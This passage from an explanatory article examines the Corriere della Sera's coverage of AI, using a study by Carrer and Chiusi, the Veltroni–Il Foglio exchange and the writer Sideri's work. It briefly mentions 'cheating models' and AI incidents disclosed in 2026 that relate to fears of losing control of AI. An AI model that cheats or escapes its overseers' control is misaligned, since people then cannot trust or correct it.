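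These critics of the AI Act argued that Europe would fall further behind the United States and China if it frightened its innovators. The argument is serious because compliance costs small companies proportionally more than large ones. But the most demanding rules cover a limited set of uses, and Europe's shortage of large AI companies began well before the Act. Expensive energy, scarce venture capital and a fragmented market matter at least as much. Corriere readers in those two months would have seen the complaint far more often than the details needed to judge it.

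The sample is also old. Carrer and Chiusi cite earlier research on 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, which found that coverage of AI grew more critical over roughly a decade. The Corriere's coverage may have changed too. In August 2026 it published a front-page appeal by Walter Veltroni, a former mayor of Rome, to regulate AI "before it's too late". In the rival paper Il Foglio, *Veltroni calls for rules on AI* (2026) mocked him for relying on a posthumous novel by Guido Morselli, the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The article called for laboratories, engineers and technical expertise, and argued that the real news was cheating models, cyber incidents and Europe's failure to match others' investment.

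Only the last of these is an argument for spending more on laboratories. Cheating models and cyber incidents are reasons to have rules, so two of Il Foglio's three points support Veltroni. Its complaint about his evidence is stronger, and it matches what Carrer and Chiusi found in 2024: an urgent call for rules supported by fiction and by the head of an American company. One front page does not show that the balance of coverage has shifted, and calls for rules were also common in the earlier sample.

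### Sideri and the newspaper's pattern

Nothing in the study connects these findings to Sideri. The chart of bylines divides signed items by the author's gender without naming them, and Carrer and Chiusi never mention him, although they discuss several other Corriere writers. He could have written several of the 200 items or none. The study also leaves out supplements and articles published only online. This is a large gap for a newspaper with so many supplements, and especially for Sideri, because it would exclude anything in Corriere Innovazione.

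The researchers come to the subject from digital rights, regard AI as inherently political and treat talk of extinction as a distraction, comparing it to *Terminator*. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 complicate their contrast between real and imaginary harms, because they did happen and are also the kind that worries people who fear losing control of AI. Charlie Beckett, who directs a media think tank at the London School of Economics, comments in the study's appendix that the four newspapers resemble many others he has followed around the world. He blames the technology industry for most of the utopian and dystopian storytelling, but also blames activists with increasingly ideological positions.

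Sideri's general statements about innovation fit the pattern in several ways. He is hopeful, and his call for innovation to be governed is about as vague as the calls for rules that Carrer and Chiusi found. His enthusiasm for Italian inventors also resembles the paper's attention to Italian companies. But he is less enthusiastic about Silicon Valley than the sampled coverage, and he accepts that innovation has losers, whereas the study found no interviews with people harmed by AI.

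Sideri's article about email departs most clearly from the Corriere's coverage of AI. Only four of the 200 Corriere items mentioned AI's effect on the environment, and none went into detail. Across all four newspapers, 17 of 563 items (3%) mentioned it. Sideri had written about the environmental impact of digital technology the year before, describing it as something that occurs every time a person presses "send". But that article was about email and appeared in another publication, so it doesn't show whether he discussed AI's environmental impact in the Corriere.
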